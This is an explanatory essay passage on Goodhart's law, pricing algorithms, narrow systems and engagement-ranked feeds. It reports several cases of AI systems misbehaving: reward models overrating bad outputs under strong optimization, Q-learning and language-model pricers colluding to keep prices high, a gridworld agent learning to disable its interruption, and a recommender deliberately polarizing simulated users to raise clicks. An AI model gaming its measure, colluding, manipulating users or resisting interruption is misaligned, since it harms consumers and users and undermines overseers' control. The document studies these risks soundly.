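A very high score is strong evidence of value when errors are normally distributed, but raising the threshold does not strengthen that evidence when errors are exponential. A power law has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common. A score of 101 then almost always comes from a huge error. Errors above 100 are hardly more common than errors above 101, so an option's value barely affects whether it passes the threshold.

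El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. When value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measure's errors follow a power law, the average value of the selected options first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back toward 0.5, the average without selection. They estimate that, with such errors, even a measure correlated 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than about the top half of options, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

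In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find a similar contrast when value has no upper limit. If errors are independent of value and have light enough tails, expected value keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the errors have much heavier tails than the value, expected value returns to the unselected average. They also examined two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but they could observe only the scores, not the errors, and they think real errors probably depend on value.

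That dependence matters because independent errors can cancel all the benefit of selection but can't make the result worse than a random choice. A more valuable option needs a smaller error in its favor to pass, so the options that pass are at least as good on average as the whole set. A system can do worse than random only if its measure overrates bad options in particular.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. It finds that dependence doesn't change the type of effect when both have light tails, but gives an example of over-optimization when the error has a heavy tail. With only a few separate options, though, one overrated option is enough to cause harm.

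### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example of a language model with three possible outputs. Each output has a true acceptability, the probability that the user finds it acceptable. Its score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward, perhaps a confident tone.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
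|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, average acceptability is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The score looks useful because it correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of outputs. But C has the highest score, so a system that always chooses the top-scoring output has an acceptability of only 0.4.

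Gans considers reinforcement learning that puts more and more weight on the score. A simpler way to optimize more strongly for the score is to sample several outputs and keep the one that scores highest.

| Outputs drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average acceptability of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
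| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly replaces B with A, but stronger optimization finds C. An operator who watched only the score would see it improve at every stage, including the stages when the outputs got worse.

Measures used in practice often score bad options too highly because the things they leave out compete for resources with the things they count. Suppose a delivery company's software plans drivers' shifts to maximize parcels per hour, and the measure doesn't include safety. Time spent on careful parking or rest breaks reduces the number of parcels delivered, so the schedule with the highest score has as little of that time as possible. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarizes a formal version of this argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which leaving some of people's preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses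 resources optimally.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when to stop optimizing, because this would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Narrow systems are sometimes easier to check, because people can recognize success without being able to define it. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing. But such a check reveals the stopping point only after the system has passed it, and only if somebody looks at the right outcome.

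### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. A company that chooses sites for wind turbines by measured wind speed could suffer all four.

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the option with the highest measurement favors lucky errors as well as real value. The site with the highest wind reading probably had an unusually windy month, so its normal wind speed will be lower. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary options fails for extreme ones. More wind means more power at most sites, but gusts on the windiest ridge may be so strong that the turbines have to shut down.

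*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that turbines slow the wind, so an area full of them may produce less power than the original readings suggested. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as landowners might by moving the gauges to more exposed spots. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives a historical example from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

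*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, since a statistician who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust for the noise. Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct because optimizing too hard takes a system away from the typical cases that people have usually checked. The boat in the lagoon fits this description, since in ordinary play a boat that hits more targets has usually gone farther around the course.

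A system that acts on the world can also cause the third kind of failure itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already consumed. The test used to choose an algorithm underestimated this drift, though its results had a correlation of 0.8 with real performance. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one that did best on the test scored 61,099 there but 986 in real use, where the best candidate scored 56,539. The model was deliberately simple, but it shows how choosing by an apparently good test can yield an algorithm that performs terribly once people respond to it.

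### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Unlike the boat, which failed at what its developers wanted, a narrow system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms that let algorithms set their prices. Each algorithm's only objective was to maximize its own firm's profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and the researchers did not instruct them to cooperate.

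The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In the main version, two firms chose from 15 prices, and each could see what both had charged in the previous round. Each algorithm kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from charging each price after each possible pair of previous prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. With 15 × 15 pairs of previous prices and 15 possible responses, the table held only 3,375 numbers.

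After many simulated rounds, the algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level. Across a wide range of settings, their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from what firms would earn by competing to what they would earn by acting as a single monopolist.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. The first firm briefly gained customers but lost more from the price war that followed. The algorithms had learned to punish a price cut and then restore high prices, a strategy that keeps a cartel together, although neither had any concept of a cartel. The firms had made no agreement with each other, which is what competition law generally targets.

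Competition normally makes a firm's profit depend on offering customers a good price, so profit is a reasonable proxy for serving them. The algorithms found strategies that were profitable without offering a good price, and the shops that used the algorithms had no reason to complain.

The simulations needed a very large number of rounds in a market that never changed, so they don't show that real shops would get the same result. The result also depends on the algorithm's design. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that algorithms could reach much more competitive prices if they also learned from estimates of what other prices would have earned.

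*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Stations that appeared to adopt it increased their profit margins only where they had competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Reduced competition would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not examine the software to confirm how it worked.

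Broad models can learn or reproduce similar behavior when given this narrow job. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues let language models set prices in a simulated market, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Because language models don't need a huge number of practice rounds first, this result removes one objection to the earlier simulations.

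### What narrowness protects against

A chess engine in a losing position may search millions of continuations for a way out, but it will not try to stop anyone from switching off the computer. To plan against a shutdown, a system needs a goal that a shutdown would set back, a model in which a shutdown can happen, and an action that makes it less likely. A shutdown might make the engine lose the game, but the engine models only the board, the pieces and the rules, and its only actions are legal moves, which don't affect the power supply.

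In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot could be dangerous and, without careful design, would resist being turned off. His robot could reason about the world beyond the board, and so could work out that it can't win games while it is off. An ordinary chess engine with the same goal is safe almost entirely because its model and actions are limited.

Even a tiny environment can include a system's off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes a grid where the agent may be interrupted on its way to the goal. The agent can reach the goal more often by taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. It may learn this strategy by trial and error without any general understanding of what an off switch is. Developers who rely on narrowness for safety therefore need to check which controls the system can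 affect, including during training, as well as how many tasks it can do.

These limits restrict a system's plans but not its effects on things outside its model. The pricing table contained no information about customers, yet customers would pay the higher prices. If pricing software added 2% to a weekly shopping bill of $50 for ten million households, each would lose $1 a week and probably not notice, but together they would lose $10 million a week. Feed-ranking systems reach even more people, so their small effects on individuals can add up too.

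Speed increases the harm a system can do before anyone intervenes. If one decision in a hundred is harmful, a clerk who makes 20 decisions an hour will make one or two harmful decisions in an eight-hour day. Software that makes two million decisions an hour at the same error rate will make 160,000 in the same eight hours. When many firms buy the same software, its faults appear in all of them, so customers can't avoid those faults by switching to a competitor that uses it too.

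### Whether narrow systems are predictable

Aguirre argues that people can govern the risks of AI tools much as they govern those of other powerful technologies, if the tools do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. One reason to expect this of narrow systems is that people know roughly what they will do, as they knew that AlphaGo would only play Go.

People couldn't predict how AlphaGo would play, however. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 cases of AI systems finding surprising solutions. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn to use that move only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and professionals now consider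 such moves reasonable.

AlphaGo's surprising move was harmless because every legal move in Go is harmless. Knowing a system's options in advance gives much less protection when some of them are dangerous, or when ordinary options become harmful in combination. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms only chose among 15 prices, each acceptable on its own. The harm came from how each algorithm responded to the other, so approving the list of prices in advance would not have prevented it.

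Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest for systems whose worst possible output is tolerable, or whose operators have time to correct mistakes.

### A narrow optimizer in charge of weapons

Weapons may satisfy neither condition. Suppose a military trains a system to decide when to launch its missiles, and penalizes it for every missile that an enemy destroys on the ground. The system can get a perfect score by launching every missile at the first alarm, since none would be left on the ground. The penalty doesn't account for the war this would start if the alarm were false. If the training simulations contained only real attacks, this strategy would also look sensible in every test.

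Such a system would need only a warning signal, a launch command and a bad measure, and no knowledge of politics, cities or people. If two countries had similar systems, one system's launch would trigger the other's. The pricing algorithms could recover from a price war within a few rounds, but the two countries could not undo a missile exchange, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

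In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be an error and reported it as one. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. The warning system was not a strong optimizer, but the incident shows that a narrow system's mistake can come close to causing a catastrophe, and that preventing one can depend heavily on a person with the authority to disbelieve the system.

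A narrow optimizer could therefore be catastrophic, but only if people first gave it fast control over something irreversible. The launch system in this example could not gain that control by persuading an officer or breaking into another computer, because it can do neither. It also could not stop its operators from disconnecting it if they noticed the fault in time.

Even a catastrophe on this scale would not necessarily end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why survivors could not adapt. A mistaken launch could kill an enormous number of people, but the launch system would do nothing to hunt down the survivors or stop them from rebuilding.

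## What engagement-maximizing recommender systems do to their users

The most widely used narrow optimizers are recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in social media feeds. They are the standard real-world example of a system that harms people by optimizing a badly chosen measure. People often confuse two claims about them. The first is that a feed optimized for engagement, such as clicks, replies and watch time, shows people things that are bad for them. The second, much stronger claim is that the feed learns to change people so that they become easier to please.

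### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed algorithm in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system first gathers candidates, including posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a machine-learning system has found elsewhere on the platform. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways. These include negative responses, such as muting or reporting, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and posts with higher scores appear more prominently.

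To illustrate the sum with invented weights, suppose a like counts for 1, a reply for 10, and a click on "not interested" for −20.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| An insulting political post | 4% | 4% | 1% | 0.24 |

The insulting post ranks higher than the photos, although users are less likely to like it and ten times as likely to say they don't want it. The optimizer ranks posts using weights that the company chooses. If the company halved the weight on replies, the photos would rank higher, with a score of 0.13 to the insulting post's 0.04.

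Platforms differ in which user behaviors they predict. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

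### Why the time horizon matters

A ranker of this kind scores each post by what the user is likely to do with it now. The score doesn't count the possibility that the post may make the user more eager to click later.

A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long series of recommendations. The reward for showing a post then includes later clicks. Developers usually discount later clicks, counting a click *k* steps ahead as γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate click counts, as in one-step sorting.

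Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts that support a favorite cause and 10% of posts that attack it. A one-step ranker, which picks each post by its own chance of a click, shows 30 supportive posts and gets 12 clicks on average. Now suppose each attack makes the user a tenth more likely to click on supportive posts, up to a limit of 75%. Showing seven attacks first is enough to reach that limit. The attacks get only 0.7 clicks on average, but the other 23 posts then get about 17, for a total of about 18. A system trained to maximize total clicks therefore has a direct incentive to show attacks that a one-step ranker would never show.

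Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the ways a recommendation can affect later reward. Developers want the system to earn reward by showing posts that the user enjoys. But a recommendation can also change the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*, and say that a system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, likewise conclude that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to manipulate users.

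One-step ranking can still change people as a side effect, and the way companies choose between rankers can add an incentive to change them. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run A/B tests, giving different users different versions of an algorithm, to find the versions that keep people coming back. If a test lasts long enough for a version to change its users, the company may select for that influence without knowing it. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they periodically copied their most accurate learners.

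### The claim that feeds make people more predictable

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized the stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes his argument that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another passage, in which Russell describes the algorithm as learning to modify the user's mind to maximize its reward.

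A recommender system can get more clicks from users whose preferences are easier to predict. If a user wants politics half the time and sport the other half, and the system can't tell which they want at a given moment, it can offer the right topic only half the time. It can be right 90% of the time for a user who wants politics nine times in ten, by always offering politics.

Russell's argument also requires that recommendations can change preferences enough to matter, that training finds a sequence of posts that does so, and that the system gets credit for what users do later. His passage begins with algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. If training scores each item separately, that measure doesn't reward changing the user. The argument therefore needs a system that optimizes over a long horizon, or a selection process such as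 A/B testing that has a similar effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that major platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations, so this condition is realistic, but it doesn't hold for every feed.

### A simulation of user tampering

To test whether a standard algorithm would learn this strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender tracked how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked, but had no direct information about the user's preferences. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. When a partisan user received a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up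 to a limit of 75%.

The researchers used Q-learning, the method from the pricing simulations, to train the recommender on two left-wing users, two right-wing users and a centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the users' leanings. It then mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with the right-wing users.

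The centrist's preferences did not respond this way, and the recommender showed that user what they already liked. This suggests that it had learned to exploit the effect where it existed, not just to follow a fixed routine. It also used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

However, the strategy earned little more reward than a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with the most successful one. About three of those ten posts would come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarized users somewhat, but by accident. Repeated training runs still produced the strategy that polarized users deliberately.

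Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation, so the result cannot show that real people react to opposing posts in this way. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) that field experiments giving people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarization. The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm trained only to maximize clicks can find and use such an effect if it exists. Finding it would be much harder on a real platform, where there are far more posts and people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feed.

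### Experiments that switched the ranking off

Most field experiments have tested the simpler question of whether changing a feed changes what people see, feel or believe. Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, together ran some of the largest on those platforms around the 2020 US election. The academics received no payment and had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

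Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their *affective polarization*, which is hostility toward the opposing party.

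*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 users that kept Facebook's ranking but moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. After up to three months, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

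These results are strong evidence against the idea that a ranked feed keeps people polarized from day to day and that switching it off would calm them. They also cast doubt on the popular account of echo chambers. Only about a fifth of US Facebook users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

But the participants already had a history with these platforms, and three months with a different feed might not undo what they had learned or change whom they followed. Milli and colleagues point out another limit. When a study changes the feeds of only some users, everyone else keeps writing posts for the old algorithm. If ranking makes politicians and journalists write angrier posts, those posts also reach people with chronological feeds.

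### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in mixed order. The newest-first list reflects whom people chose to follow, so the difference between the two lists shows what the ranking added.

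The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the newest to the ranked ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted in general but a poor one for political tweets, which is a limited real-world case of Goodhart's law.

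The study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in opinion. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

### An experiment that switched the ranking on

If a feed affects people mainly when they first start using it, switching it off later may do nothing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the other 1,200 or so the chronological one.

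Among those 1,200, turning on the ranking increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning off the ranking had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

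Differences between the two feeds may explain this. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed showed posts from news organizations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in it, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. People who switched the ranking on also started following more accounts run by conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so much of what they read stayed the same.

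This could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes, but comparing the effects of turning the ranked feed on and off gives weaker evidence than either experiment alone. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, although people had chosen their original setting. Those who had opted for a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one than other users would. Adjusting for age, education and other measured differences did not remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits could contribute to it. The effects also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

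The worry is that a ranking system can shift its users' political opinions without their asking for it or noticing. A shift toward conservative or liberal opinions is not in itself a harm.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues tested how seeing more or less partisan hostility and antidemocratic content affects users. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 US users of X install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

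Seeing 91% fewer flagged posts for a week made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing 23% more made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterward.

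The ranking of hostile posts can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents. The experiment did not measure how much hostility X's own algorithm adds, because no participant had a neutral feed. In an exploratory analysis, political posts received more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts received no more than milder ones. An engagement ranker may therefore promote hostility partly by promoting politics in general.

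Removing the hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people visited, shared or liked. This suggests that companies could reduce this harm without losing much engagement. However, the test lasted only a week and could have missed a small loss.

### Changing the objective

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative objectives for much longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time.

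| Alternative ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the parties |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value |
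| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources |

Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own, which narrowed the gap between the two by about 1.5 degrees. The gap had been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this reversed roughly two and a half years of widening. All five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, but only those for Add News and the version that moved toxic posts down were individually significant. The pooled result is significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence in a study with ten main outcomes, but it is consistent with what Piccardi and colleagues found.

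Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's algorithm had already been maximizing time spent, a ranking designed for another purpose should not have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without hurting their business. The result also illustrates that a feed can optimize strongly for its score without maximizing the measure the company presumably cares about.

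Users' reported experience of the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added content from accounts people did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The study found no effect on well-being, political knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed its own algorithm might have a larger effect. It would also change the incentives of people who write posts. However, of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 responded to the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups, but the people who remained may not be typical.

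Another possible objective is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking each user's ten highest-rated tweets from the roughly 20 they had judged. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, that hostility fell sharply, and users did not see more content from their own side. Because the simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, it can't show what a platform with millions could do.

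Long-horizon systems need a different kind of correction, because even a good measure of satisfaction could reward changing what satisfies people. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a proposal to model a user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user does. The system would then get no reward for changing the user. But a user who developed a genuine interest in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. To fix that, the designer would have to distinguish natural changes in preference from those the system caused, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do so.

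### How much of the harm comes from the optimizer

The field experiments changed different things, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | Three months | None detected; 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
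| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off on X | Seven weeks | On: opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Off: none detected. Polarization unchanged |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added on X | One week | About 2 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder toward opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Six months | Polarization down by 0.027 standard deviations |

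Stray and colleagues found an effect far smaller than Nyhan and colleagues could have ruled out. The null results from Meta and the later positive results are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that feeds have small average effects on political attitudes over weeks or months. None of these experiments can measure the effect of growing up with such a feed, or of everyone using one at once.

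Some of the harm clearly comes from the ranking. In the comparison by Milli and colleagues, users' choices of whom to follow could not account for the extra anger, and on reflection users did not want the political tweets that the algorithm picked.

Users' own choices contribute too, since they kept the attacks on their opponents when they picked tweets for themselves. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) shows how a ranking can magnify such preferences. In its model, a click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by active engagement, such as a like or a share, can add 101. People with extreme views engage more actively. If they do so after one click in five and moderates after one in twenty, an extreme reader's click adds 21 points on average and a moderate's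 adds 6. Extreme articles rise, and moderates then click on them because they are near the top.

The researchers also ran this loop with hundreds of human participants. They compared a neutral ranking with one that combined a large reward for active engagement with separate lists for left, center and right. People read more extreme and more polarized news under the combined ranking, though the researchers did not measure whether this changed their opinions. Counting some people's reactions much more heavily than others' was enough to shift what people read, without any incentive to change anyone.

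The part of a recommender's effect that comes from content producers is the hardest to measure. People learn what a ranker promotes and write accordingly. Experiments on individual users miss this, along with other effects on public debate as a whole. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to five years of political and news discussion on Italian Twitter. When they simulated giving everyone a chronological feed, users spread their attention across more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. This suggests that a feed can divide public debate without detectably changing any one person's attitudes. But the simulation took the posts as given, so it also leaves out how writers would respond.

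Companies choose the measure their recommender systems optimize, the weights and any exceptions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* says that earlier versions of X's code openly favored posts by its owner, Elon Musk, while the current version learns its preferences from what attracts attention. That makes it harder to tell a company's decision from a side effect of optimization. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The conservative tilt they observed therefore can't be entirely his doing, but nobody has measured how much of it was. Even if a tilt comes from engagement alone, the company is partly responsible for it once researchers have pointed it out, because the company can change the weights.

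On this evidence, the optimizer causes a modest part of the harm. It reliably selects angrier political content than people would otherwise see or say they want, and this can slightly change how they feel about their political opponents. Larger claims about how feeds have affected politics depend on long-term and society-wide effects that these experiments could not measure.

The example therefore supports the claim that engagement is a flawed measure much better than it supports Russell's claim. To test Russell's claim, researchers could give one group a one-step ranker and another a long-horizon ranker trained on the same measure, then check which group's clicks became easier to predict. None of these field experiments did that. The shift Gauthier and colleagues observed also doesn't look like a general push toward extremes, since it was in one political direction and left affective polarization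 unchanged. It lasted at least partly because people kept following accounts they had found through the feed, and a ranker that optimized only for the next click could have shown them those accounts.

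## Which safeguards fit which hazard

Most safeguards block one route to harm, so it helps to know which route is likely for a given system. The table lists answers to the five questions of the hazard profile for misuse of a broad system, influence through answers, and proxy optimization. In proxy optimization, a system strongly optimizes a measure that stands in for what people want.

| | Misuse of a broad system | Influence through answers | Proxy optimization |
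|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the harmful aim?** | The user | Usually nobody, though training may reward an effect on readers | Nobody; the operator chose a measure that leaves something out |
| **What does the system contribute?** | Missing knowledge on many subjects | Answers that people trust | Strong selection, repeated constantly |
| **By what route does the harm arrive?** | The user carries out the advice | Readers believe the answer or act on it | The system's choices reach people directly |
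| **What bounds the harm?** | The user's skill, materials and numbers | How many people rely on the answers | What the system controls, and how soon someone corrects it |
| **How would anyone notice?** | From requests, purchases or the attack itself | By comparing people who got different answers | By measuring something other than the proxy |

If a user supplies the harmful aim, a safeguard can refuse or delay the request, or report the user. When a chatbot flatters people or a feed makes them angry, usually no user is to blame, so the developer has to change what the system is rewarded for.

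Withholding the knowledge an attacker needs also deprives honest people who need it. Reducing how strongly a system optimizes often takes less away from users. For example, a video feed that optimizes a little less strongly still shows people videos they like.

The route from a system's output to harm determines who else can intervene. Someone who wants to build a weapon has to buy materials, and the seller can check the order. Someone who reads a system's answer can still ask another person before acting on it. A feed shows the viewer its selection within a second, before anyone else sees it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the conversation limits how far harmful persuasion by a chatbot can go.

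One successful attack could kill many people, so safeguards against the worst misuse have to work nearly every time. A feed does a little harm to each of a very large number of people, and a remedy that halves that harm is well worth having. But the operator may not know about the harm, because watch time doesn't measure it and people who enjoy flattery don't report it.

### Safeguards against misuse

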